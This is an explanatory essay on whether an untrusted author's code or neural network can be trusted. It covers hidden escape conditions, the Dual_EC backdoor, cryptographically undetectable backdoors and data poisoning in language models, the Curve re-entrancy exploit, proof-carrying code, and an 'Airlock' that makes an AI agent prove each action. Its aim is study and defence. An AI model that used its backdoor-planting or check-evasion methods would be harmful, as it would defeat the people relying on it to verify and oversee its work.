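Ten runs of one AI model are likely to share many blind spots. Different models may also share some if they learned from similar text or their developers trained them on similar examples. Human reviewers share blind spots too. All the judges of the 2022 Solidity contest missed Richards's trick. Reviewers may also put in less effort if they expect somebody else to catch the problem. Braz and colleagues cite research suggesting that developers sometimes introduce vulnerabilities because they rely too much on other members of the project.

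Ben can reduce the overlap by choosing reviewers who work in different ways. For example, one person could read the source, another could read the bytecode, and an AI model could attack a running copy. Each should report to him before seeing the others' conclusions, and Ada shouldn't know in advance who they are.

Each extra reviewer also adds false alarms. If four independent reviewers each wrongly flag 10 percent of honest programs, and Ben rejects anything that one of them flags, he turns away 34 percent of honest authors. If both sides defect after a rejection, an honest Ada averages about 2.31. A decoy that could earn 50 and has a 2.6 percent chance of passing averages about 2.25, so honesty is still slightly better for her. If Ben can investigate each warning before he rejects a program, he turns away fewer honest authors and makes honesty more attractive.

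## Can a backdoor be impossible to find?

Better reviewers would catch some of the flaws that people miss now, but mathematics and cryptography limit what any reviewer can find. Ben needs to know which of these limits apply to Ada's program.

### No method works for every program

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether that program has a particular behaviour, unless all programs have that behaviour or none do. The theorem concerns what a program does when it runs. It is easy to check a program's text, for instance to see whether it mentions the Recorder.

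The proof relies on Alan Turing's discovery in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose Ben had a perfect checker that could determine whether any program would ever refund Ada without a delivery. Given any program M, he could write another program:

```
run M, ignoring any payments it tries to make
pay(Ada, 100)
```

The new program reaches its second line, which refunds Ada without a delivery, if and only if M stops. Ben could therefore use the checker to find out whether M stops. No procedure can do this for every M, so the perfect checker cannot exist. A similar argument works for other behaviours.

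Any checker must fail on some programs, but Ben can refuse every program that he can't show to be safe, as DupocBot does. Some honest authors will lose a deal this way, though they can often avoid this by simplifying their code, supplying a proof or using a restricted language that excludes the difficult cases.

Smart contracts on Ethereum largely avoid the problem. The network charges for each step and halts any call that uses up its allowance, so every call ends. Ben could in principle find out everything a call might do by trying all possible inputs, but a single 256-bit number has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, which is too many to try, and an author can hide an escape behind one of them.

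### Conditions that a reader can see but not resolve

Suppose Ada adds these lines to the deposit program:

```
release(x):
    if hash(x) is 7c41...e9 and balance is 100:
        balance = 0
        pay(Ada, 100)
```

A *hash function* turns any input into a number of fixed length. Calculating a hash is quick, but with a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find an input that matches a given hash. If Ada chose x first and then calculated its hash, she can take back her money whenever she likes. If she typed the number at random, probably nobody will ever find a matching input, and the lines are harmless. The program could be identical in both cases, so a more careful reader or a better AI model wouldn't help Ben unless it could break the hash function.

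Ben can refuse this program, because a deposit doesn't need such a condition. Refusing is harder when an honest program would need one too. On a blockchain, the check "sender is Recorder" confirms that somebody signed the message with the secret key to the Recorder's account. Ben can see the account's address, but he can't tell from it whether Ada has a copy of the key.

The choice of a number in the program can sometimes be evidence against a backdoor. Suppose a different version of the program is meant to destroy Ada's money if she fails to deliver, by sending it to an account that nobody can use. Ada may secretly have the key to that account if its address looks random, but she almost certainly doesn't if the address is all zeros, because finding a key for an address chosen in advance is impractical.

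### The constants in Dual_EC

The same question arises about published numbers in cryptographic standards. The best-known example comes from Dual_EC, a random number generator that NIST, the US standards agency, introduced in the 2000s. Programs use random numbers to create secret keys, so anyone who can predict the random numbers may be able to work out the keys.

Dual_EC uses two constants, P and Q, which are points on an elliptic curve. Such points can be added together, and adding Q to itself e times gives another point, eQ. *Dual_Ec_Drbg backdoor*, a demonstration of the attack, explains that calculating eQ from e and Q is easy, but finding e from Q and eQ is very hard. At each step, the generator has a secret number s. In simplified form, it outputs sQ and uses sP to produce its next secret number.

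Suppose that whoever chose the constants picked e first and set P = eQ. Then

sP = s(eQ) = e(sQ).

Someone who knows e can multiply one output, sQ, by e to get sP. This gives them the generator's next secret number, which lets them predict all its later output. The real generator leaves out a small part of sQ, but they can try every possible value of the missing part.

Anyone reading the standard could see that P and Q might have this relationship, but could not calculate e or tell whether anyone else knew it. The evidence came from outside the standard. Bernstein and Lange (2016), in *Failures in NISTs ECC standards*, describe news reports from September 2013 indicating that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had put a backdoor in Dual_EC. The NSA was also spending $250 million a year on a programme whose aims included influencing commercial standards.

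### The origin of the elliptic-curve seeds

The reports cast suspicion on other numbers from the NSA, as Cook (2026) recalls in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*. In 2000 NIST had published elliptic curves that now help secure much of the web. The NSA had supplied a "seed" for each curve without explaining where it came from. The standard uses the seed's hash to set part of the curve, so nobody can start with a weak curve and work backwards to a seed. But the NSA could have tried one seed after another until it found a curve with a weakness that only the NSA knew about.

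In October 2026, *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that Anthropic's AI model had traced the NIST curve seeds to an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock. This contradicts an old story that an NSA employee made the seeds by hashing a joke about deserving a raise. *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) confirmed the finding with a separate program. For the widely used curve P-256, the clock showed 01:52:34 on 16 August 1997, and the seed was the 1,842nd that the generator produced.

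The discovery limits how many seeds the NSA could have tried. The years 1997 and 1998 contain about 63 million seconds. The generator can produce several usable seeds from each starting time, and for unexplained reasons, about half of the usable ones were missing from the standard. Valsorda therefore allowed for 16 candidates per second, or about a billion (2³⁰) in total. The most serious attack that critics had suggested would have required choosing from 2⁷⁰ seeds, about a trillion times as many. The joke would have been less reassuring because its author could have reworded it as often as necessary.

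### Constants with an open explanation

An author can avoid some of this suspicion by taking constants from a familiar source, such as the digits of π. Cryptographers call these "nothing-up-my-sleeve" numbers. They would have prevented the trick with Dual_EC, because an author who derived P and Q by hashing two different stretches of the digits of π would have had practically no chance of knowing e.

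But the author still has some choice. *How to manipulate curve standards* (2015) points out that a dishonest designer needs only a curve and an explanation that the public will accept. Suppose Ada can choose among 20 familiar constants, 10 ways of writing their digits, 5 standard hash functions and 10 starting points. She then has 10,000 combinations, each with a respectable explanation. If one result in 10,000 has a weakness that only she can recognize, she has a 63 percent chance of finding at least one weak result.

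Ada and Ben can remove most of this freedom by making the number together. Each picks a random number and publishes its hash. Once both hashes are public, they reveal the numbers and combine them. Neither can change their number after seeing the other's, although either could still refuse to reveal theirs.

### Neural networks with nothing to see

A commitment program might use a neural network, for example to judge from photographs whether Ada's goods have arrived. The network's behaviour depends on its *weights*, often millions or billions of numbers that the computer adjusts during training. Ben can read all of them without finding anything like a suspicious line of code.

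*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays a company to train a network to assess loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it slightly. The backdoor is *undetectable* if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the network from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. "Efficient" means the running time doesn't grow too fast as the problem gets larger.

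They proved two main results, which differ in what the bank can examine:

- With *black-box* access, the bank can run the network but not look inside it. If *one-way functions* exist, which are easy to calculate but hard to reverse, then every training method has an undetectable backdoor.
- With *white-box* access, the bank has all the weights and the training data. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, then undetectable backdoors exist for networks trained with a method called random Fourier features.

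Most cryptographers believe both assumptions, and the lattice problems are the basis of newer encryption designed to withstand quantum computers.

The black-box backdoor resembles Ada's hash condition. It adds a check for a digital signature. Somebody who looked inside the network might notice the check, but even with the full description, they could not find an input that triggers the backdoor unless they had the key.

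The white-box backdoor leaves nothing for the bank to notice. The dishonest company uses the agreed method and data, and tampers only with the random numbers that training starts from. It can even show them to the bank, because they look like ordinary random numbers. But the theorem covers only networks with one hidden layer, and modern language models have many. Goldwasser and colleagues also left open whether this backdoor would survive further training.

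### Deeper networks and poisoned data

A 2024 paper, summarized in Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extends these results to some language models, even with white-box access. It assumes *indistinguishability obfuscation*, a powerful technique for scrambling programs that is still far too slow for practical use. Even the honest networks in the 2024 paper have to contain scrambled programs, so a real buyer might well find them odd.

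Bogdanov and colleagues' own theorem applies to more natural networks, including ones with many layers. The first layer must compress the input with fixed random weights, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much. The backdoored and honest networks are so statistically similar that even unlimited computing power would barely help distinguish them. If the first layer compresses its input 10,000 times, the advantage over guessing is about 1 percent, ignoring smaller factors in the formula.

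The key to this backdoor is a fixed change that Ada can add to any input. The changed input is very different from the original, but the network gives almost the same output for both. In a small test with pictures of clothes, Bogdanov and colleagues altered a picture of an ankle boot. The network's outputs for the original and altered pictures were closer to each other than its outputs for the original and a different ankle boot. The key doesn't let Ada choose any output she wants. She could use it to pass off an altered record as a genuine one, but only if the altered record served her purpose.

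Honest networks of this kind also contain such pairs of inputs, but finding them without the key is impractical. As with the hash condition, Ben can't find out what Ada knows.

Some backdoors are easier to recover. In *data poisoning*, an attacker adds training examples that teach the network to respond to a trigger. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that if the trigger affects training only through the labels on these examples, a defender can learn to recognize it from as many labelled examples as the attacker used. The defender does this by repeating the attacker's training, so the attacker cannot teach the network a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the attacker and the defender either both succeeded or both did no better than chance.

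This helps more against an outsider who tampers with Ada's data than against Ada. She trains the network herself, so she can also manipulate its random numbers or weights. Ben may also have no examples of the trigger to learn from before she uses her backdoor.

### Checking one input at a time

If Ben can't tell whether a network has a backdoor, he may still be able to tell whether a particular input sets one off. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied this as a game:

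1. The attacker chooses a function that answers yes or no, and the range of inputs it will receive.
2. Chance selects one input as the trigger.
3. The attacker makes a backdoored version that gives the wrong answer on the trigger but differs from the original on at most a small fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender gets either the original function with an ordinary input or the backdoored one with the trigger, and has to decide which.

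A defender with unlimited computing power almost always wins if ε is far smaller than 1/d. Here d is the *VC dimension*, which measures how flexible the allowed functions are by the largest number of inputs for which they can produce every possible combination of answers. The defender learns a simpler function that fits the given function's answers to ordinary inputs, then checks whether the two agree on the suspicious input.

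Any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples has an efficient defence. For decision trees, which reach an answer by asking a series of yes-or-no questions, the defence is even faster than learning. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to count the questions, because a special rule for a few inputs needs an unusually long series of questions. But if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defence works for the class of all reasonably small circuits, which is broad enough to include obfuscated programs.

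The positive results assume that the trigger is random. Christiano and colleagues note that an attacker who could choose the trigger could too easily plant an undetectable backdoor. Ada would normally choose her own trigger, so even these results may not protect Ben.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare another approach to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them. They illustrate it with a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for 15 percent of inputs, scattered at random. Suppose it works with remainders after division by 100, and Ben wants to add 27 and 45. He picks a random number, say 60, and uses the program three times:

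```
27 + 60  = 87
45 - 60  = 85      (because -15 + 100 = 85)
87 + 85  = 72      (because 172 - 100 = 72)
```

The answer is correct, and because the program never received 27 and 45 together, an error planted for that pair had no effect. All three steps are correct about 61 percent of the time. If Ben repeats the process with different random numbers and takes the most common answer, he can make an error very unlikely.

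Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved that related methods work for some machine learning models. These methods require no assumptions about the model's author, but the correct answers must follow a suitable pattern, such as being close to a linear or polynomial function of the input. A price formula might meet this condition, but judging from a photograph whether a crate contains the right goods probably wouldn't.

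Ben could instead try to control how a network of that kind is trained. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that the trainer could prove that it followed an agreed method, using random numbers supplied by the customer or generated by both sides together. The proof takes considerably more computing than the training alone. Ben also has to know which method and data to ask for, and if he leaves those choices to Ada, she can use them to plant a backdoor.

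## Does requiring simple code keep decoys out?

Ben can't count on finding every escape, but he can refuse programs that leave too much room for one. He could announce that he will rely only on programs that meet one or more of these rules:

- The program is short, counting all the code it calls.
- Its author wrote it in a restricted language, which lacks the features that deceivers find most useful.
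- It is a copy of a known template, in which the author has only filled in the blanks.

A length limit lets Ben ask what every line is for, and it leaves Ada fewer versions to try against the usual review tools. But it isn't enough on its own. Åkesson needed only 66 lines, and Yee's voting program, Pvote, had room for a planted bug in a few hundred lines. A restricted language rules out particular tricks in programs of any length. A template removes nearly all of Ada's choices. For the deposit program, she could fill in only the accounts, the amount and the deadline, and Ben could compare everything else character by character.

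That comparison is as strict as CliqueBot's, but the strictness does Ben little harm, because Ada can correct her copy and resubmit it before he turns anyone away. He still has to check the blanks, where she could name one of her own accounts as the Recorder. Someone other than Ada also has to write and review the template.

### Languages in which every program stops

If a language requires every loop to have a maximum number of repetitions and doesn't let functions call themselves, every program in it eventually stops, and a reader can calculate a limit on how long it runs. For example, a loop that repeats at most 20 times, inside another that repeats at most 30 times, runs its contents at most 600 times.

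This prevents a program from stalling forever, but Ben still may not know what the program does before it stops. The hash condition that could refund Ada contains no loop, so it would still be allowed. A language that lets readers work out what a program does in every case must also limit what the program can respond to.

### Programs whose outcomes a reader can calculate

Barasz and colleagues studied a class of programs of this kind for the Prisoner's Dilemma. These *modal agents* can test only what is provable about the opponent's moves, either against themselves or against simpler programs named in advance. Three examples are:

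```
DefectBot:  always defect
FairBot:    cooperate if it is provable that
            the opponent cooperates with FairBot
TrollBot:   cooperate if it is provable that
            the opponent cooperates with DefectBot
```

FairBot is DupocBot without a limit on the length of proofs. No computer could search every proof, but a reader can work out the result without searching, because the programs can be written in provability logic, which expresses only part of what arithmetic can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* explains that a fixed procedure can decide every question in this logic, although no procedure can do so for arithmetic as a whole.

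Arbital's *Fixed point theorem of provability logic* gives a method that works through numbered levels:

1. At each level, "X is provable" counts as true if X is true at every lower level.
2. Level 0 has nothing below it, so everything counts as provable there.
3. After a limited number of levels, the answers stop changing. The final answer is the move that the program makes.

The table applies this to four cases, with C for cooperate and D for defect.

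| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FairBot's move against DefectBot** | C | D | D | D | D |
| **TrollBot's move against FairBot** | C | C | D | D | D |
| **FairBot's move against TrollBot** | C | C | C | D | D |
| **FairBot's move against a copy** | C | C | C | C | C |

DefectBot defects at every level, so FairBot defects against it from level 1. TrollBot's move depends on how FairBot treats DefectBot, so TrollBot defects against FairBot from level 2, and FairBot defects against TrollBot from level 3. When FairBot meets a copy of itself, nothing starts such a chain, so both cooperate, as expected from Löb's theorem.

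Ben could settle any pairing of modal agents this way. Barasz and colleagues also proved that these programs respond only to their opponents' behaviour. If two opponents provably behave alike, a modal agent must treat them alike, so its author can't hide a trigger that recognizes Ben's program by its text.

The same theorem shows that CliqueBot is not a modal agent. Ada couldn't write the deposit program as a modal agent either, because modal agents can't refer to dates, payments or senders. They also can't make general statements about all programs, such as "cooperate with any program that nobody can exploit". *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* describes another limit, in a game where one player wins if two choices match and the other wins if they differ. If one player picks at random from any mixture of modal agents, the other can find a modal agent that almost always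 wins. Each player could guarantee an even chance of winning by tossing an ordinary coin.

Modal agents can also fail to cooperate with honest programs that are more complicated than they are. WaitFairBot, for example, defects at the first few levels and only then searches for proof of cooperation. FairBot never cooperates with it because of those lower-level defections. Barasz and colleagues report that every modal agent that defects against DefectBot also fails to cooperate with WaitFairBot if WaitFairBot waits long enough.

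Real programs must limit their searches for proofs, which makes them much harder to analyse. Duclaux and colleagues set out to prove the result of every pairing of eight Prisoner's Dilemma programs, each a few lines long. Their formal work, which also covers other programs and partial transparency, fills about 159,000 lines, yet the results of two pairings still depend on an unsolved problem. In both, one program's move depends on its failure to find a proof, and confirming that failure may take a longer proof than the opponent's own limit allows. A program can therefore be short and still be hard to understand.

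### A contract language that tries to prevent misleading code

Vyper is a smart contract language that looks much like Python. Its documentation says it should be "maximally difficult to write misleading code", and puts simplicity for readers ahead of simplicity for writers. The language therefore leaves out several common features.

| Missing feature | How it could mislead a reader |
|---|---|
| Modifiers, which attach code from elsewhere to a function | A harmless name can stand for code that changes the program's records |
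| Inheritance, which builds one contract on another | Readers have to work out which of several functions with the same name will run |
| Several functions with one name | One version could record a greeting while another takes the user's money |
| New meanings for symbols such as "+" | An apparent addition could send a payment |
| Inline assembly, or low-level instructions | Searching for a variable's name no longer finds every place that changes it |

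The honeypot with two variables named `owner` relied on inheritance, which Vyper doesn't have. Vyper also doesn't give authors direct access to the locations where a contract stores its data, which rules out Iglesias's trick in the 2020 Solidity contest of disguising one location as another. But Vyper's compiler then has to choose the locations, and in 2021 its developers made a mistake in the code that does this.

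The mistake affected a protection against *re-entrancy*. When a contract sends ether to another contract, the recipient's code runs before the sender's function has finished. The recipient can call the sender again while its records are out of date. The deposit program avoids this by setting its balance to zero before it pays. Some programs can't update their records first, so they use a lock, which Vyper authors add with a single line:

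```
@nonreentrant("lock")
def add_liquidity(...)

@nonreentrant("lock")
def remove_liquidity(...)
```

Because both functions name the same lock, neither should be able to start while the other is running. But three versions of the compiler gave each function a separate lock. OtterSec's *Vyper hack timeline* shows this in one pool's compiled code, where `add_liquidity` checks storage location 0 and `remove_liquidity` checks location 2.

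According to Vyper's own account, the developers were trying to stop locks from overlapping with other data when they removed the lines that checked whether a lock already had a location. No test covered two functions that shared a lock. The developers corrected the fault in November 2021 and added the missing test, but they didn't realize that contracts already in use were vulnerable, so they didn't warn anyone.

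On 30 July 2023, attackers used the fault against Curve, an exchange where investors deposit currencies in pools and receive tokens that represent their shares. One attack worked as follows:

1. The attacker deposited 40,000 borrowed ether and received about 32,000 pool tokens.
2. The attacker began a withdrawal. The pool sent ether before it had updated its record of how many tokens existed, and the payment started the attacker's own code.
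3. That code deposited another 40,000 ether. The lock should have prevented this, but `add_liquidity` checked a different location.
4. Using the outdated record, the pool issued about 82,000 tokens for the second deposit. The attacker exchanged tokens for more than the two deposits were worth and kept about $11 million.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2023), in *Benevolent hacker pulls back $5.4 million targeted in $52 million Curve Finance*, gave an early estimate of $52 million in losses, which DL News later put at $61 million. Kirui (2023), in *Curve Finance Recovers over 70% of Hacked Funds*, reported that the hackers had returned about $53 million by 7 August. DL News says that Curve's community later voted to compensate investors with $44 million in Curve's own tokens.

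Anyone who read the source of these pools would have seen the lock and had good reason to believe it worked. Vyper kept the source simple by moving the complicated part into the compiler, which fewer people check and may not check thoroughly. ConsenSys Diligence's *Vyper Preliminary Security Review* (2019) describes a one-week review of the language that aimed only to identify what remained to be done before a full audit.

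The fault seems to have been an accident, but Ada could exploit one like it. She could write correct source code and choose an old compiler version with a suitable fault. If Ben compiled her source with the same version, his bytecode would match hers because it would contain the same error. He should therefore choose the version himself and look up its known faults, or have someone read the bytecode.

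### Inspection devices with a 1970s processor

Simplicity rules can also apply to hardware. The 2015 Underhanded C Contest imagined a warhead inspection. Real devices for this kind of inspection are called *information barriers*, and both the host country and the inspectors have to trust them.

In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, Kütt and Glaser (2019) note that almost 30 years of research had produced no widely accepted device. Most earlier projects discussed simplicity as a way to build confidence, but one ran Windows XP and others used programmable chips with proprietary parts.

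Kütt and Glaser used an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor dates from the 1970s and has 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in a modern processor. They argue that it is easier to trust mainly because it has so little computing power that hiding a useful backdoor in the software would be extremely difficult, and because its designers had no reason to plant a backdoor for warhead inspections that nobody had yet planned. Enthusiasts have also photographed the chip, worked out its complete circuit and built working copies from individual transistors.

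The researchers added two circuit boards, one to power a standard radiation detector and one to turn its signals into numbers. The software takes up about 4,000 bytes. It sorts gamma rays into 256 energy channels, combines these into 12 broad bands, and calculates

χ² = Σ (M − T)² / T,

where M is the number of gamma rays measured in a band and T is the number in the reference scan. If the reference has 10,000 in one band and the new scan has 10,400, that band adds 16 to the total. The device rejects an object if the total exceeds an agreed limit, which Kütt and Glaser provisionally set at 100.

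In the test, the genuine object was a cobalt source, and the false one was the same source with some weakly radioactive caesium added. The device measured each 150 times, taking two to three minutes per measurement, and the results clearly separated the two.

That shows that very simple hardware can carry out the test, but the false object wasn't designed to fool it. Because the final comparison uses only 12 totals, a fake that reproduced them would pass even if its radiation differed within the bands. Narrower bands would make faking harder, but might also cause the test to reject more genuine warheads. Inspectors would also have to confirm that the processor was an old 6502 and not a modern chip in an old case. Kütt and Glaser planned to study X-ray microscopy and ways to date components for this purpose.

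### What simple code leaves out

A rule about length invites authors to move code elsewhere. Ada could reduce the payment part of the deposit program to one line:

```
settle(day):  escrow_library.settle(day)
```

The escape could then be in the library, so Ben should count the library's code too. But that will put many honest programs over his limit, because they rely on large libraries for routine tasks.

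Short programs can also omit cases that matter. The deposit program doesn't cover the case where Ben refuses the goods. If he locks his warehouse until day 31, the Recorder has no delivery to report and Ben collects 100 units. Ada could protect herself with a few more lines, but each addition gives Ben more to check. An omission can also help a dishonest author. If Ada leaves out a safeguard that Ben needs, she can say she was trying to meet his length limit.

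Even a correct program may be too crude for the agreement that both sides want. Ada loses the whole deposit if she is a day late, and after day 30 the program gives her no reason to deliver. If there is a 20 percent chance that bad weather will delay her by two days, she expects to lose 20 units and may raise her price to cover this. A penalty of 10 units a day would reduce the expected loss to 4 and give her a reason to deliver even after the deadline, but the program would need more code and an accurate record of the delivery date.

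Requiring simple code hurts parties with unusual needs most. An AI agent that wants to make a promise depend on many conditions, or on a neural network's output, may be unable to write code that Ben will accept. A good template can even make its position worse. Suppose that 90 of 100 authors are honest and only 4 of those 90 need custom code, while all 10 dishonest authors want it. Then 10 of the 14 custom programs are decoys, which is above the two-thirds limit in the earlier example, so Ben should refuse all 14 unless he can tell them apart. The dishonest authors can switch to the template, where they have fewer ways to cheat, but the 4 honest ones can't get the agreement they need.

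### Building agreements from reviewed parts

Supporters of simplicity rules can reply that most agreements need little original code. Deposits, deadlines, daily penalties and dispute periods appear in many contracts, so experts could review each part once and let everyone reuse it. A 5,000-unit review is too expensive for a single 100-unit deposit, but it costs only 5 units per deal if 1,000 deals share it.

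Vyper supports this approach by letting authors combine separate pieces of code. It also requires them to mark any piece that might change the contract's records, so Ben knows where to look most closely.

Modal agents show how much a program can gain by referring to another simple program. FairBot cooperates with programs that always cooperate, even though it could safely defect against them. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot defects against them because it also requires proof that its opponent would defect against DefectBot, but it still cooperates with FairBot and with its own copies. Barasz and colleagues proved that a modal agent must refer to at least one other program to reliably cooperate with FairBot while defecting against programs that always cooperate.

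The reply is convincing for common agreements such as Ada's deposit, but weaker when the parts affect each other. In the earlier example, a 10-day pause and a 35-day delay on changes each looked harmless, but together they let Ada take back her money. Ten parts can form 45 pairs, which reviewers could reasonably check, and 120 groups of three, which would take much longer. A fault in a popular part also puts every agreement that uses it at risk, as happened with Curve's pools.

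## What does a machine-checked proof guarantee?

Ben can ask Ada to prove that her program fulfills the commitment, rather than restrict what she may write. A computer can check the proof for him, so he doesn't have to search her code for ways out of the commitment.

### A program that comes with a proof

In 1997 the computer scientist George Necula proposed *proof-carrying code*, a way to run a stranger's program safely. In Ben's case, it works as follows:

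1. Ben chooses a safety rule.
2. His software reads Ada's program and produces a list of statements called *verification conditions*. If they are all true, the program obeys the rule.
3. Ada sends a proof of each statement.
4. Ben's *proof checker* confirms that every step follows from earlier ones by a fixed set of logical rules. If any step fails, he rejects the program.

Suppose his rule is that the deposit program must never pay out more than it has received. Let R be the total received and P the total paid. Ada proposes an *invariant*, a statement that is true before and after every call:

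balance = R − P, and the balance is never negative.

If this is always true, P can't exceed R. Ada has to prove that it is true at the start and that each part of the program keeps it true.

| Part of the program | What changes | What Ada must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Nothing yet | 0 = 0 − 0 |
| `deposit` | The balance goes from 0 to 100, and R rises by 100 | If 0 = R − P, then 100 = (R + 100) − P |
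| `record_delivery` | None of the three amounts | Nothing further |
| `settle` | The balance goes from 100 to 0, and P rises by 100 | If 100 = R − P, then 0 = R − (P + 100) |

Each proof takes a line of arithmetic. If Ada removes line 10, the balance stays at 100 after a payment, and a second call tries to pay again. The last condition then becomes "if 100 = R − P, then 100 = R − (P + 100)", which is false. No other invariant would help her, because the program breaks the rule however well she disguises the change.

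Ada had to think of the invariant, but Ben's checker only has to check her reasoning. Kang and Kim (2026) explain the difference in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*. Checking a proposed proof always ends within a number of steps that a computer can calculate in advance, while searching for a proof has no such limit in general. A search that gives up after a set number of attempts will miss infinitely many provable statements, however those attempts are chosen. Proof-carrying code leaves the search to Ada, who wants the deal and knows how her program works.

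AI has made the search much easier. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* mentions that Anthropic has announced a complete proof of that theorem in 13 million lines of Lean. Nobody could carefully read a proof that long, so anyone who relies on it is relying on the checker.

In Necula's design, Ben also has to trust the software that produces the verification conditions, since a mistake in it could leave one out. Andrew Appel's later version, *foundational proof-carrying code*, has a smaller *trusted base*, which is everything that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold but isn't covered by the guarantee. It defines the processor's instructions in logic, and Ada proves directly that the machine code obeys the rule. Ben has to trust only those definitions, the rule and a small checker, though Ada has to produce longer proofs.

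A proof about machine code also protects Ben from Ada's compiler. If the compiler added a backdoor that broke the rule, the proof would fail. But de Oliveira Silva and Quintão Pereira (2025) point out in *Certified Compilation based on Gödel Numbers* that proof-carrying code establishes particular safety properties and doesn't exclude malicious behaviour in general. For example, a version of the deposit program that always refunds Ada would still obey the rule about total payments.

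### Compilers with a proof

Authors usually find it easier to prove things about source code than about compiled code. Ben can rely on a proof about source code only if the compiler preserves the program's meaning. CompCert, a C compiler developed by Xavier Leroy and colleagues, comes with a machine-checked proof that it does. Its main theorem is roughly that if the source program has a well-defined meaning and CompCert compiles it without reporting an error, the compiled program does only what the source allows.

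The theorem doesn't show that the source is safe, so CompCert would faithfully translate an escape that Ada had written into it. It doesn't apply to C programs whose behaviour the language leaves undefined. Åkesson's warhead program is one of these, because its two main files give different sizes for the numbers they share. The theorem also doesn't cover some of the surrounding tools, such as the linker, which joins separately compiled files.

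In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested C compilers with large numbers of randomly generated programs. According to kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, they found no bugs in CompCert's verified optimization stages but found some in its then-unverified front end, the part that first processes the source.

CompCert solves only part of the problem Thompson described. The proof concerns the compiler's design, but Ben runs an executable. De Oliveira Silva and Quintão Pereira note that the guarantee no longer holds if somebody has tampered with that executable. Another compiler has to build CompCert and could insert a backdoor into it. Ben can use diverse double-compiling to test that compiler.

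De Oliveira Silva and Quintão Pereira propose checking each translation instead. Their compiler, Charon, comes with a method for calculating one number from the source and another from the compiled program. Each position in a program corresponds to a prime number, and each kind of instruction to a power. If the codes for "a", "+" and "b" are 4, 3 and 7, the expression a + b becomes

2⁴ × 3³ × 5⁷ = 33,750,000.

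Every whole number above 1 has only one set of prime factors, so two programs with the same number contain the same instructions in the same order. The method currently works for a small C-like language without pointer arithmetic, which many real C programs use. Ben also has to trust the program that calculates the numbers, although the rules are simple enough for him to write his own.

### A verified program with two bugs

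A more recent test produced a similar pattern to Yang and colleagues' results. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a compression program, and proved that it works. One of the main theorems states that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte gives back the original data. As kirancodes.me describes, the tester gave a Claude agent the code in 2026 without its proofs or documentation, so that the agent wouldn't assume it was free of bugs. The agent used *fuzzing*, which runs a program on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs. In more than 105 million runs over about 19 hours, it found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find two bugs elsewhere:

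- **The archive reader.** This part of lean-zip opens ZIP files, and nobody had proved anything about it. A file of only 156 bytes could claim to contain several exabytes of data. The program tried to reserve that much memory and crashed.
- **Lean's runtime.** Every Lean program relies on this supporting software, which is written in C++. To store n bytes, it reserved n + 24. If n was the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wrapped round to 23. The runtime reserved 23 bytes, and the program could then write far more data than they could hold. All versions of Lean at the time had this bug.

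The first bug was outside what the theorems covered, and the second was in the trusted base. An author who wanted to deceive Ben could hide a flaw in either place. Ada might prove `settle` correct but put her escape in an unproved function that also handles the money. So Ben needs to know which parts of her program the proof covers, and should treat the rest like any other unproved code.

### Proving each action instead of the whole program

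Nobody knows how to prove much about what a large language model will do. The Proof-Carrying Contracts of Ciliberto and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring a proof for each action an AI agent takes, so nobody has to read the agent's code.

The parties sign a contract written in a formal language. It lists terms that must be true at every moment, the tools the agent may use, what the agent can see, and how the contract ends. Each tool has a *model*, which describes everything that might happen while the tool runs, including failures and changes that other people make.

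The agent runs inside the *Airlock*, software that holds the money and documents covered by the contract and controls all the tools. When the agent wants to use a tool, three things happen:

1. The Airlock works out what the agent has to prove.
2. The agent submits a proof.
3. The Airlock checks the proof. If it is correct, the Airlock carries out the action. Otherwise nothing happens, and the agent receives the reason and can try again.

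Let s be a possible state of the system, v what the agent can see, and C(s) the claim that the terms are true in s. Roughly, the proof must show that for any s consistent with v, if C(s) is true, then C(s′) is also true for every state s′ that could arise during the action under the tool's model. The agent therefore has to allow for everything it can't see. The model must also permit at least one s′, because otherwise an action it didn't cover would pass automatically, with no outcomes to check.

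The world can change while the agent is preparing a proof. Between actions, the Airlock regularly runs a *control step*, which checks the situation and ends the contract if waiting longer might break the terms. The agent's proof must remain valid for a stated number of these steps, after which it expires.

### A trip arranged by an untrusted agent

Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate the design with a family that hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, including fees. It may send the family's passport only to the right consulate and book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. An AI model that both sides chose in advance rates the hotels from photos and reviews. The Airlock holds a separate 300 euros, which the agency earns once its agent proves that it has booked all three nights and obtained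 the visa. If the visa is refused or 30 days pass, the family gets the 300 euros back.

| What the agent tries | Result |
|---|---|
| It tries to book Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission | Rejected, because the hotel has no rating |
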